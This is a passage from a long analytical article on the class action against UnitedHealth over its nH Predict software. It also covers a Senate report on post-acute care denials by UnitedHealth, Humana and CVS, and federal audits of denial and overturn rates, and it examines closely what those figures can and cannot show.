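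In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken's records show the fractures, that he received physical therapy in early July 2022, that it did not cover services after the denial, and that appeals were submitted on his behalf. It denies delegating his claim, or anyone's, to an algorithm.

*Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp and colleagues, 2026) lists ten stays among seven patients in which UnitedHealth stopped paying after roughly 8 to 19 days. One patient, Frank Perry, lost coverage in four separate stays. An eighth patient, William Hull, allegedly received no approval for any post-acute care. UnitedHealth disputes some of this, and says its records show that it approved a rehabilitation hospital stay that Perry's estate accuses it of refusing. The list would be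 much stronger evidence if it included the predicted length of each stay, because a strict insurer that ignored its software could also have stopped payment this early.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. Patients can challenge the medical merits of a Medicare denial through Medicare's appeals process, but not through a state-law suit for damages. Tunheim let two claims continue, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith implied in contracts. In its coverage document, UnitedHealth told members that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about their care, and a court can determine whether the company kept that promise without deciding who needed nursing care. In June 2025 Tunheim confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of that document's terms.

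This makes the case narrower than its publicity suggests. Whether UnitedHealth breached the contract depends on whether the clinical staff it promised really made the decisions, regardless of how accurate the program was. The court will have to consider how much judgement people must exercise to count as having made a decision. The contract's wording may help UnitedHealth, since coordinators are presumably clinical staff too. But if the company punished coordinators for departing from the prediction, it would be hard to argue that the decisions were theirs.

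The plaintiffs are suing three companies and no individual doctors. But UnitedHealth's defence against the claim about software relies on the physicians who reviewed the cases. The more convincingly it shows that they used independent judgement, the more clearly each denial becomes the responsibility of the physician who signed it.

### What UnitedHealth must disclose

Most of the public detail about nH Predict has come from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must give the other relevant evidence. UnitedHealth wanted to limit discovery at first to whether the program had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused to divide discovery in this way. Her March 2026 ruling on what the company had to hand over, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), gave each side part of what it wanted.

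| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | Documents on its design, goals, approval and use, and the names of its developers | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
| Claims policies and training | Those for skilled nursing facilities, from 2017 onwards | Those for rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals |
| Finances | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and the savings it projected | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |
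| Investigations | Documents on government inquiries into nH Predict or AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms and AI tools |
| Staff | Evaluation, pay and discipline records for post-acute care coordinators and medical directors | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |

UnitedHealth must also disclose who sits on its internal AI Review Board and how the board oversaw the program. The plaintiffs' lawyers say the company first told them that no such board existed, then acknowledged it under a slightly different name. UnitedHealth must also supply the names and contact details of the physicians and coordinators who took part in ending coverage for a sample of 300 patients. The plaintiffs can then question them, as well as the executives who described the decisions.

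The staff records should show whether the 1% target affected anyone's pay or job, and the documents from before July 2019 allow a comparison with the period before UnitedHealth used the program. But without the data and the code, the plaintiffs cannot check whether nH Predict's estimates are systematically too short, or worse for some groups of patients than for others. Elkins was not persuaded that this material was relevant to a contract claim, which seems right because the claim is so narrow. The case could therefore reach a verdict without anyone outside the company learning how well the program predicts.

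The plaintiffs received the documents later than Elkins had ordered. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* reports that the company asked for another month because there was so much data and some records were nearly nine years old. The documents go to the plaintiffs' lawyers and become public only if they appear in open court filings.

### Premiums and the proposed class

In August 2026 UnitedHealth Group asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine (*Defendants’ Motion to Amend*, 2026). Under this doctrine, customers generally cannot recover money by arguing that a price was too high if the company had filed that price with a regulator. Courts reason that a refund would in effect replace the regulator's price with one set by a judge.

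The defence targets how the plaintiffs want to calculate their losses. The plaintiffs argue that members overpaid because they paid for a plan in which clinicians would review their claims but received a cheaper kind of review. Members' premiums are derived from bids that insurers submit each year to the federal agency that runs Medicare, so UnitedHealth can argue that the premiums are filed rates.

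In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the patients' lawyers objected that UnitedHealth had known about the overpayment theory since 2023 and had waited too long to raise its new defence. They also cited an earlier Minnesota case in which the doctrine did not protect an insurer that had never disclosed the disputed practice to the regulator. If the court takes the same view here, the result may depend on what UnitedHealth told Medicare about nH Predict. On 1 September, after a 41-minute hearing, Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to raise the defence, but the court has not yet decided whether it is correct.

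The overpayment theory matters because the plaintiffs want to represent everyone in the same position. Losses from missed care differ from patient to patient, and proving them could require the court to consider the medical questions that Tunheim excluded. An overpayment is easier to calculate for thousands of people. It may also be small, since many Medicare Advantage plans charge no premium beyond the one for Medicare itself. The plaintiffs alternatively claim ordinary contract damages, but these would probably be harder to prove for a whole class.

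Another difficulty is determining who belongs to the proposed class, which consists of people who lost benefits "due to" UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict since November 2019. This could require working out whether the program caused each denial. The plaintiffs respond that UnitedHealth ran a single system that prevented individual decisions altogether. That argument is much stronger if they can show that staff had to follow the predictions, which is another reason the coordinators' records matter.

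The court had not certified a class when UnitedHealth filed its latest answer in September 2026. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification, set an April 2027 deadline for the last brief on that request, and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. These dates may already have been extended, because at the September hearing Elkins moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to mid-October and told both sides to propose extensions for the remaining deadlines (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026).

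The delay is hard on elderly plaintiffs. In July 2026, their lawyers filed *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026) to have William Hull's executors take his place. By September, estates were pursuing the claims of five of the eight patients.

In December 2023, patients filed a parallel suit, Barrows v. Humana, in federal court in Kentucky. It concerns the same program, because naviHealth also worked for Humana, the second-largest Medicare Advantage insurer. Potter describes the facts as nearly identical and reported in late September 2026 that Humana was still defending the case. A ruling in Minnesota would not bind the Kentucky court, and a contract claim there would depend on what Humana promised its own members.

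### The "90% error rate"

Much of the publicity about nH Predict cites an error rate of 90%. *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, a note on the 2025 ruling by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, quotes the plaintiffs' allegation that UnitedHealth relied on a model it knew "has a 90% error rate". Posts marked "BREAKING" spread the figure again in September 2026, nearly three years after the complaint. Potter, a critic of UnitedHealth, explained to his readers that the figure is the share of challenged denials that were eventually reversed.

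The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If that figure and the alleged 90% reversal rate are both right, then of 10,000 patients who lose coverage, 20 appeal and 18 win. The reversals are 0.18% of all the denials, and the denials of the 9,980 patients who don't appeal are never tested. The 0.2% figure is doubtful for these patients, since appeals are far more common in Medicare Advantage as a whole.

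In their January 2026 motion, the plaintiffs' lawyers, Riebel and colleagues, used a different figure, writing that appeals had reversed over 80% of prior authorisation denials. UnitedHealth Group disputes that this is true of its own denials and says part of the allegation appears to rest on data for the whole Medicare Advantage market. Even if correct, the figure concerns decisions made before admission, whereas most of the named patients lost coverage during a stay.

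A more basic problem is that appeals review denials, not predictions. nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient will need, so its error is the difference between that estimate and the number of days the patient actually needs. Suppose it predicts 17 days for someone who needs 19. The estimate is fairly good, but a denial on day 17 would be wrong, and the patient should win an appeal. If it predicts 17 days for someone who needs 40, but the coordinator ignores the estimate and keeps approving care, the prediction is far off and there is no denial to appeal. Measuring the error rate would require comparing predictions with the later recovery of patients whose coverage did not depend on them.

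## What three insurers' internal documents show about automation and denials

Six months before patients sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a Senate subcommittee began asking the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers how they decide on post-acute care. UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS Health, which owns Aetna, eventually gave it more than 280,000 pages of emails, minutes, presentations and training materials. Together they covered nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members.

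*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, covers 2019 to 2022. Democrats held the Senate majority in 2024, so their aides wrote the report and chose which passages to quote. The denial rates are harder to dispute because the insurers supplied them.

### Denial rates from 2019 to 2022

The table shows the share of admission requests that each insurer initially denied. It covers skilled nursing facilities, rehabilitation hospitals (which provide more intensive therapy) and long-term acute care hospitals (which treat patients who remain critically ill for a long time).

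| Insurer and facility | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth, skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealth, rehabilitation hospital | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealth, long-term acute care | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana, skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| Humana, rehabilitation hospital | 55.4% | 42.3% | 49.5% | 51.3% |
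| Humana, long-term acute care | 57.3% | 39.9% | 49.5% | 61.4% |
| CVS, skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |
| CVS, rehabilitation hospital | 39.3% | 37.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% |
| CVS, long-term acute care | 61.7% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 72.5% |

For the three kinds of facility combined, UnitedHealth denied 10.9% of requests in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019. By LeadingAge's count, skilled nursing denials rose from 3,016 to 34,359 over that period.

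The company's denial rate for all types of care rose only slightly, from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022. Post-acute requests are a small part of the total, so a steep rise in their denial rate has little effect on the overall rate. Regulators collected only the overall rate.

Comparing an insurer's post-acute denial rate with its overall denial rate can also mislead. In 2022 the three insurers denied post-acute requests at similar rates, 24.6% at Humana, 22.7% at UnitedHealth and 25.9% at CVS. Humana's post-acute rate was more than 16 times its overall rate, while those at UnitedHealth and CVS were about three times theirs. Humana's multiple was larger because the company approved almost all other requests.

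### UnitedHealth's approval model

In early 2021 UnitedHealth tested a program it called the "HCE Auto Authorization Model", after its Healthcare Economics department. The model sorted requested procedures into those it could approve automatically and those it held for the company's reviewers. It factored in how often UnitedHealth already denied the service, the potential for fraud and waste, and how much an automatic approval would save in staff costs.

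Clinicians still made every denial, but denials rose when the model was tested. In April 2021 the committee overseeing utilisation review heard that the model had produced "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate". According to the minutes, the increase was valid because reviewers had found "contraindicated evidence missed in the original review", meaning evidence against the request. The committee tentatively approved the model in May, although some members worried about the cost of more manual reviews.

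The committee's explanation could be right, since some of the original approvals may have been mistakes. But denials would also rise if reviewers took the model's failure to approve a request as a hint that the request was flawed. UnitedHealth could have tested these explanations by asking doctors who did not know the model's output to judge the extra denials. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reports no such check and does not give the size of the increase.

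The test also provides little evidence about nursing care. The model handled medical procedures in general, so if it had greatly increased denials in everyday use, UnitedHealth's overall denial rate should have risen.

The same committee approved a second tool, Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, which points reviewers to the important evidence in a file. Members asked whether it might introduce bias, and heard that the nurse or doctor was responsible for checking the evidence. They also heard that it cut six to ten minutes from each review. The tool therefore relied on clinicians to catch its errors, although its main benefit was reducing the time they spent on each file.

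### naviHealth and the appeals project

In March 2021 UnitedHealth was preparing to move its post-acute care requests to naviHealth. A presentation from January 2022 describes a naviHealth coordinator running nH Predict while the patient is still in hospital, "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement". UnitedHealth told the subcommittee that the document is wrong if it implies that the program decided admissions. It is unclear who wrote the notes, so they are weak evidence of what coordinators did.

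In another document, from April 2022, naviHealth's staff were told not to "guide providers or give providers answers" when providers phoned with a request. LeadingAge takes this as an order not to help. It could equally be a rule against coaching callers to give answers that lead to approval.

In December 2022, UnitedHealth employees met to discuss how naviHealth could use machine learning. The company was losing many appeals over post-acute care, and the group wanted to "identify cases which may result in an appeal" and act on them earlier. When they met again in January 2023, they considered using past appeals to flag similar cases and asked what reviewers could do "to change the outcome of the appeal".

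About 15% of naviHealth's requests still came through a portal without its checklist, and for those requests staff more often had to ask the provider for missing information. Collecting that information at the start was a sensible part of the process because it should prevent some wrong denials.

A tool that predicts which denials patients are likely to appeal is more worrying. Few patients appeal, so an insurer could correct those denials and leave the same mistakes in the others. Its overturn rate would fall, making it look more accurate to anyone who relied on that figure. The emails show that employees discussed the idea, but not that UnitedHealth built the tool. CVS had a similar plan to predict the number of appeals in 2020 but never put it into use.

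### What CVS counted as a mistake

In October 2022, CVS estimated that automatically approving up to 174,000 inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, which works out at about $76 per approval. It calculated that its 225,000 denials of such admissions had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs. At about $11,000 per denial, automatically approving one admission that CVS would otherwise have denied would cancel the staff savings from about 145 automatic approvals. These figures cover all of CVS's insurance business, not just Medicare Advantage.

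The same trade-off had already shaped a model that CVS began developing in 2019 to predict which inpatient requests its staff would approve. CVS trained it on requests from 2017 and most of 2018, then tested it on later ones at two settings. "Maximize auto-approvals" let the model approve requests until the expected cost of wrong approvals equalled the saving in staff time. "Maximize savings" approved fewer requests, keeping the saving larger than the cost.

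| Result for Medicare Advantage requests | Maximize savings | Maximize auto-approvals |
|---|---|---|
| "Mistake" rate | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Net financial result | Gain of about $3.6 million | Loss of more than $400,000 |

The test covered nearly half a million requests, so even a gap of 0.6 percentage points meant extra approvals that would have cost CVS more than $8 million in care.

A "mistake" was a request that the model approved but CVS's staff thought the company should have denied. The test therefore measured agreement with the staff, who could be wrong. If they had wrongly refused nursing care to a certain kind of patient, approving a similar patient would count as a mistake. A model tuned to avoid such mistakes would send those patients back to manual review, where staff might well refuse them too.

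Even at the cautious setting, the mistake rate was 5.2% for post-acute admissions, against 0.5% for ordinary hospital admissions. CVS's planners then suggested that the model automatically approve 12.2% of Medicare Advantage admissions overall but only 2% of post-acute ones. The insurers say their software can only approve care. That could be true under this design, and almost every patient who needs expensive care after hospital would still have to wait for a reviewer. CVS did not use the model to decide admissions in the years the Senate staff examined, and introduced it in May 2023 for skilled nursing facilities only.

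### CVS's other savings

CVS's denial rate for nursing care stayed between 18% and 20%, but the number of post-acute requests it reviewed rose by 57.5% from 2019 to 2022, while enrolment grew by about 40%. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations suggests that CVS was reviewing more of this care. However, according to a footnote in the Subcommittee's report, CVS has consistently required approval for every stay in a post-acute facility. The extra requests may simply have come from hospitals referring more patients.

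There is better evidence that CVS valued prior authorisation for the money it saved. In 2022 CVS put aside a plan to reduce the number of prior authorisations because the effect on savings was "too large to move forward". In January 2019 it had expected its Medicare division to receive 16% more requests for procedures that year, while the reviewing team shrank from 242 people to 220. Each reviewer would have had about 28% more requests, and CVS was relying on automation to make that possible.

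In a January 2022 email exchange, a senior employee listed the "MD referral rate", the share of cases that reach a doctor, among the year's goals. The employee's boss wanted to cut only unnecessary referrals. The subcommittee interprets the reply to mean that the boss would judge success partly by how often doctors denied the cases they received. A high denial rate might show that nurses were referring the right cases, but a doctor who knew of the target could also feel pressure to deny more of them.

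The savings forecast that grew most was for a different tool, an AI system from the outside vendor Post-Acute Analytics that monitored patients in nursing facilities through their electronic records. In April 2021 a CVS vice president had about a week to find $19.5 million in Medicare savings for 2022, and the team proposed deploying this tool, among other measures. CVS at first expected it to save about $4 million a year, but by November the company was forecasting $77.3 million over three years.

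The larger forecast assumed that CVS would expand the programme, which started in Ohio and Kentucky. Both sums are projections, not recorded savings, and CVS ended the programme in 2023. The company had also planned a medical review team for post-acute care, to be evaluated partly on how much it shortened stays. That would have given clinicians a reason to shorten care regardless of what the software predicted.

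### Humana's templates and training

Humana's documents are mostly about how it instructed its reviewers. In late 2019 a lead medical director revised the templates for letters refusing admission to rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals. In emails, he called the changes "important for denial purposes" and said the criteria in them were the main reasons Humana could "uphold a denial on appeal". But the subcommittee accepts that the new wording was generally clearer and stated Medicare's criteria accurately.

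Humana also held regular conferences at which reviewers judged a sample case. In May and June 2020 it gave seven reviewers a request for long-term acute care, and in June they split four to three in favour of denial. Two further sessions on long-term acute care hospitals, in November and December 2021, drew more than 120 reviewers each, and in both the correct answer was to deny. In the December slides, Humana stressed that the hospitals are a "high cost intervention" and suggested questions for the patient's doctor. In other Humana training cases, the correct answer was to approve.

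Some of Humana's medical reviewers objected to letters that suggested hospice (care for dying patients) as an alternative. In June 2022 the company made that wording optional, for use only where it fitted the patient. But in a training script from March 2023, the company still raised hospice and told new physicians that "a vast majority of these cases will not meet necessity criteria". A doctor who hears this before opening a file may expect to deny the request, and an algorithm's prediction could have the same effect.

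The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations says its evidence does not show how far Humana may have used automation or predictive tools to deny requests. The subcommittee suggests that contractors such as naviHealth had more freedom to leave people out of decisions, because Humana's policy used the term "augmented intelligence" for its own staff and "artificial intelligence" for third parties. This difference in wording is weak evidence, especially since the policy's guidelines also covered third parties where applicable.

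### Whether automation caused the rise

UnitedHealth's denials rose as it moved post-acute requests to naviHealth, which seems to be the strongest evidence against software. However, its nursing denial rate had already nearly tripled between 2019 and 2020, before the move. The nH Predict software may still have contributed to that earlier rise, because UnitedHealth later said under oath that reviewers were already running nH Predict reports on some nursing requests in 2019.

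Rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals are a better test of whether nH Predict caused the rise in denials, because naviHealth says it does not use the tool for either. UnitedHealth denied roughly 48,000 more post-acute requests in 2022 than in 2020, and nearly half of the increase was in these hospitals. If naviHealth's statement is true, something else must explain that part of the increase, such as new staff, stricter instructions or pressure to save money.

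Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, but its nursing denial rate fell from 7.1% in 2019 to 6.3% in 2022. Having the contractor and its algorithm was evidently not enough to raise denials, although Humana may have used them differently. CVS denied nearly one in five nursing requests throughout the period, including well before it introduced its approval model. UnitedHealth's denial rate rose ninefold but remained below CVS's.

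Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022. The subcommittee links this increase to the training sessions, which may have contributed, but it can be explained without an algorithm and perhaps without much effect from the training. The 2020 rate was an unusual starting point because Humana had relaxed some requirements during the pandemic, and the 2022 rate was only 7% above that of 2019. Nearly half of the increase since 2020 had already appeared in the 2021 figures, although the two large sessions took place in the last weeks of that year. UnitedHealth's and CVS's denial rates for long-term acute care hospitals also rose in 2022, without Humana's training.

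None of this explains why UnitedHealth's nursing denials tripled between 2020 and 2022 while the other two insurers' rates changed little. The cause was probably particular to UnitedHealth. naviHealth is an obvious candidate, but the admission figures don't separate the effects of its software from those of its staff and procedures. The figures also leave out decisions to end a stay, for which naviHealth's staff used the predictions most. The subcommittee called the data troubling "regardless of whether" technology or human discretion led to the decisions.

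A patient who is denied coverage may still get care by winning an appeal. *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries*, a study of 7.3 million people, found no association between being in Medicare Advantage and the kind of post-acute care patients received. Medicare Advantage patients had fewer days of care than those in traditional Medicare, similar death rates and slightly better recovery of function. These averages make widespread serious harm from the insurers' methods unlikely, although the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. The averages also cannot rule out harm to the patients whose requests an insurer refused.

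### The insurers' replies and later pressure

All three companies rejected the report in statements quoted in *Medicare Advantage plans ‘intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits’*, from Becker's Hospital Review. UnitedHealth said the report mischaracterised its practices and ignored Medicare criteria "demanding greater scrutiny around post-acute care". Those criteria may explain why insurers deny post-acute care more often than other care, but not why UnitedHealth's denials rose, since according to the Senate staff the admission criteria had changed little since 2019, apart from temporary relaxations during the pandemic.

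CVS objected that many of the documents were outdated, or were drafts that did not reflect final decisions. This is fair for the approval model and the abandoned appeals project, but not for the denial rates. CVS also cited a perfect score in a Medicare audit, but the audit tested compliance with rules for 2024, so it has no bearing on the earlier years. Humana called the report partisan and "laden with errors". It said it had pointed out mistakes after seeing heavily redacted excerpts, and that the staff had refused to correct them. Its statement did not identify the mistakes.

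The subcommittee wanted Medicare to collect denial rates for each type of care, audit insurers whose rates jump, and require safeguards against software influencing reviewers. The agency told Politico (2024) that it was reviewing the report. In December 2024 it proposed more detailed reporting and new limits on AI, but its final rule in April 2025 contained neither. Blumenthal (2025), the Democratic senator who had led the inquiry, complained about this in a letter to Humana.

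Magistrate Judge Elkins cited the report's figures when she ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents going back to 2017, according to *Senators press healthcare insurers over denials* (Snowbeck, 2026).

In July 2026 Blumenthal and a Republican colleague, Josh Hawley, wrote to all three insurers that newer federal data "suggest that little has changed". In its letter to UnitedHealth, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) asks how many of the company's post-acute reviewers are doctors and how it keeps predictions from unduly influencing clinicians. Snowbeck quotes UnitedHealth's public answer: "We do not use AI for clinical denials." The auto authorisation model also left denials to clinicians, who denied more requests when it was tested.

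UnitedHealth has since reviewed its own medical policies, the written criteria that its reviewers apply. *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reported in November that the company found minor problems in how it develops these policies. The company did not evaluate how reviewers apply them to patients.

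## Federal audits of denied nursing and rehabilitation care

The Senate staff's denial rates cover three companies and stop in 2022. In June 2026 the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which audits Medicare and other federal health programmes, published two studies of 19 companies. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers admission to skilled nursing facilities, and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers long-term acute care hospitals and rehabilitation hospitals.

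Both studies use requests from June 2024. The 19 companies had 29.3 million members, about 86% of Medicare Advantage enrolment, according to *OIG Report Highlights Concerns With IRF Denials, Overturns by Medicare Advantage Plans* (Dehoff, 2026). That month they handled about 3,200 requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 19,400 for rehabilitation hospitals. HHS OIG counted the insurers' decisions but did not judge the cases itself, and its investigators acknowledged that the data cannot show whether denials were inappropriate, Healthcare Dive reported.

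### Denials, appeals and delays

The first three rows of the table give the studies' results, as KFF reports them. The last two rows follow from those rates.

| Requests from June 2024 | Long-term acute care hospital | Rehabilitation hospital | Skilled nursing facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that insurers denied | 65% | 54% | 12% |
| Denials that patients or providers appealed | 36% | 31% | 18% |
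| Appealed denials that insurers reversed | 36% | 43% | 95% |
| Reversals as a share of all denials | 13% | 13% | 17% |
| Denials that nobody appealed | 64% | 69% | 82% |

Of every 1,000 requests for skilled nursing, insurers denied 120. Patients or their providers appealed about 22 of those denials, and insurers reversed about 20 of them on appeal. Insurers reversed 17% of all nursing denials and upheld about 1%, and the other 82% were never appealed.

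Insurers overturned appealed denials of nursing care at more than twice the rate for rehabilitation hospitals. But a smaller share of denied nursing patients appealed, so the shares of all denials that were reversed are much closer. Patients seeking a rehabilitation hospital were far more likely to end up without approval. Of 1,000 requests for a rehabilitation hospital, insurers denied 540 and reversed about 72 of those denials, leaving about 468 patients without approval, compared with about 100 of 1,000 for nursing.

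Even patients who win an appeal have to wait for care. LeadingAge reports that appeals over nursing care took six days on average, and that 17% took ten days or more. At that average, the 22 patients in the example would wait about 130 days in total, mostly for care that the insurer then agrees to cover. Patients usually wait in hospital, where many Medicare Advantage plans charge members by the day.

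In *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, Henry quotes HHS OIG on the medical risks of delayed care. Patients who wait longer for a rehabilitation hospital after a brain injury tend to recover less function, and extra hospital days expose patients to infections and falls. This evidence comes from other research on delays, not from the audited patients.

### Differences between companies

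That June, these insurers' denial rates for nursing care ranged from 0.4% to 23%. All of them must follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria, so those with similar patients should have had similar rates.

*Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, from Becker's, gives the rates for the two kinds of hospital.

| Insurer | Long-term acute care hospital | Rehabilitation hospital |
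|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 71% | 66% |
| Humana | 72% | 54% |
| CVS | 80% | 51% |
| The other 16 companies | 42% | 41% |

Some smaller companies were just as strict. Molina denied 64% of requests for rehabilitation hospitals, and Highmark denied more than 70% of requests for long-term acute care, according to Healthcare Dive.

For-profit plans denied 13% of nursing requests, compared with 8% for non-profit plans. HHS OIG suggests that financial incentives may explain part of the gap. That is plausible, but the plans may also differ in their members, hospitals and contractors. A low denial rate doesn't prove that an insurer decides well, because an insurer that denies 0.4% of requests may be paying for care that some patients don't need.

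In their July 2026 letter to UnitedHealth, two senators on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations used the studies to question the company's recent claims that it was reducing prior authorisation. The studies cannot test those claims, because they cover June 2024, before the subcommittee's own report and a year before the industry's 2025 pledge. The Better Medicare Alliance, an industry group, made a similar objection in Fierce Healthcare's *OIG*, a news report on the studies.

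The senators also wrote that the disparities had persisted or grown. They cited a rise in UnitedHealth's nursing denials from 12.6% in 2022 to 12.9% in June 2024, but that difference is too small to mean much when one figure covers a year and the other a month. UnitedHealth's denial rates for both kinds of hospital had fallen since 2022, while Humana's and CVS's had risen. *Big Medicare insurers often deny requests for nursing-home stays* (Mathews, 2026) puts the nursing denial rates of all three companies at around 13%. If the figures are comparable, Humana's rate had doubled since 2022 and CVS's had dropped by about a third.

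### What an overturn rate can prove

The 95% overturn rate is probably not a good estimate of how often insurers wrongly deny nursing care, because people probably don't appeal at random and insurers probably reverse some correct denials as well as mistaken ones.

Patients with a good alternative have less reason to appeal. Rosemary Bartholomew, the lead author of the studies, told Mathews that people who did not appeal may have received cheaper care, such as home health care, which the investigators did not examine. Some of them probably managed well at home, and the insurer may have been right to deny them nursing or rehabilitation care.

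But some patients with strong cases don't appeal either. In *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026), Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, points out that older people with cognitive decline may find it especially hard to appeal. They may also be among those who most need nursing care. It is therefore unclear how the unappealed denials compare with the appealed ones. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17% of nursing denials were wrong, and if all the unappealed denials were wrong too, the figure would be 99%. The appeals data cannot narrow that range, and the true figure could be below 17% if insurers reversed some sound denials.

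An insurer may reverse a sound denial because it has received new information. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, complained that HHS OIG had ignored cases in which a provider's office later supplied something missing from the request, according to *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*, also from Becker's. But missing documents probably don't explain most of the 95%. The same hospital staff presumably prepare requests for all three kinds of facility, and insurers reversed fewer than half of the appealed denials for the other two.

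An insurer may also reverse a denial because losing at independent review could hurt its quality rating. KFF suggests that insurers that expect few appeals may prefer to do this.

An insurer can save money by denying nursing care even if it gives in on every appeal. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) gives the average payments in traditional Medicare in 2018 as $11,592 for a nursing stay and $3,089 for home health care, a difference of about $8,500. If an insurer denies 120 of 1,000 nursing requests, offers home care instead, and gives in on all 22 appeals, it loses about $190,000 in savings on those appeals and keeps about $830,000 from the 98 patients who didn't appeal. Real savings would differ, because insurers negotiate their own prices and not every patient would use home care. The insurer saves this money whether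 or not its denials are sound. Stays in the two kinds of hospital cost more, which may be one reason insurers contest more of those appeals.

UnitedHealth received 42% of the nursing appeals and reversed the denial in 99.7% of them. Either almost every appealed denial was a mistake, or the company gives in almost every time someone appeals. If it simply gives in, its reversals are nearly useless as evidence about individual cases. The other companies must have reversed about 92% of their appealed denials for the overall rate to reach 95%, so UnitedHealth alone does not explain the high average.

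Yaver proposes requiring insurers to explain each reversal. Regulators could then tell whether a denial was wrong from the start, followed a billing error, or came before a change in the patient's condition. Without such explanations, an overturn rate cannot serve as an error rate. The 90% figure in the Lokken suit's *Class Action Complaint* (2023) has the same weakness.

### The 2022 study of case files

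HHS OIG had used a better method in its 2022 study, reviewing a random sample of denials whether or not anyone had appealed them. It drew 250 prior authorisation denials issued by 15 large insurers in the first week of June 2019, of which 247 were eligible. Experts in Medicare's coding and coverage rules checked the files, and a physician read the records when a case depended on medical necessity. If that physician thought the care was necessary, or wanted other opinions, three physicians discussed the case and could call the care necessary only if they agreed.

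HHS OIG estimated that 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%), or about 133 of every 1,000 denials. Insurers reversed about 28 of those 133 within three months, and the other 105 still stood. In the sample, insurers reversed every wrongful denial that someone appealed, but most patients with a wrongful denial evidently did not appeal.

A reader relying on overturn rates would have expected a much worse result than 13%. HHS OIG had earlier found that insurers reversed about 75% of appealed denials from 2014 to 2016. That figure comes from different years and includes refusals to pay for care already given, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

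The 13% may be too low, because one physician's opinion was enough to uphold a denial, while three had to agree that the care was necessary. The study also covered all kinds of services, with a sample too small to give a separate rate for post-acute care, and the 13% is not an estimate for nursing care in 2024.

Many of the wrong denials came from insurers' own criteria, such as a rule that a patient must have an X-ray before an MRI scan. Others came from demands for documents that the insurer already had or didn't need. Several of the wrong denials concerned post-acute care. One insurer refused to approve a rehabilitation hospital for a patient with a broken thigh bone and suggested a nursing facility or care at home. The physicians disagreed because the patient was also recovering from pneumonia and needed a doctor's supervision.

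Insurers can make all these mistakes without AI. The study's clearest examples of software errors came from a separate sample of denied claims for care already given. An estimated 18.1% of such denied claims met the rules. In one case, an insurer's system chose the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapy provider, so the provider appeared to be outside the insurer's network. The insurer discovered the error only when HHS OIG asked about the case, and said it might have affected 163 other claims. Unlike a reviewer's misreading of a single file, a programming error can recur until someone notices it.

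Re-reading files has its own limitation, because experts can disagree about them. HHS OIG's *Unclear Medicare Requirements Led to Differing Interpretations of Inpatient Rehabilitation Facility Documentation* describes an earlier audit of rehabilitation hospitals in traditional Medicare, in which HHS OIG concluded that $5.7 billion, or 84% of the money it examined, had paid for care that was not reasonable and necessary. AHIP cites the finding as a reason for insurers to check such care.

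HHS OIG reports that representatives of the rehabilitation industry later reviewed 158 claims and put the error rate in "the high teens to low twenties". They explained their reasoning on 19 claims that they considered compliant, and Medicare agreed on 14. The industry has an interest in a low error rate, but Medicare's partial agreement suggests that the rules leave room for dispute. If only one person reviews each file, an audit could mistake such a dispute for an insurer's error.

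### naviHealth and other reviewers

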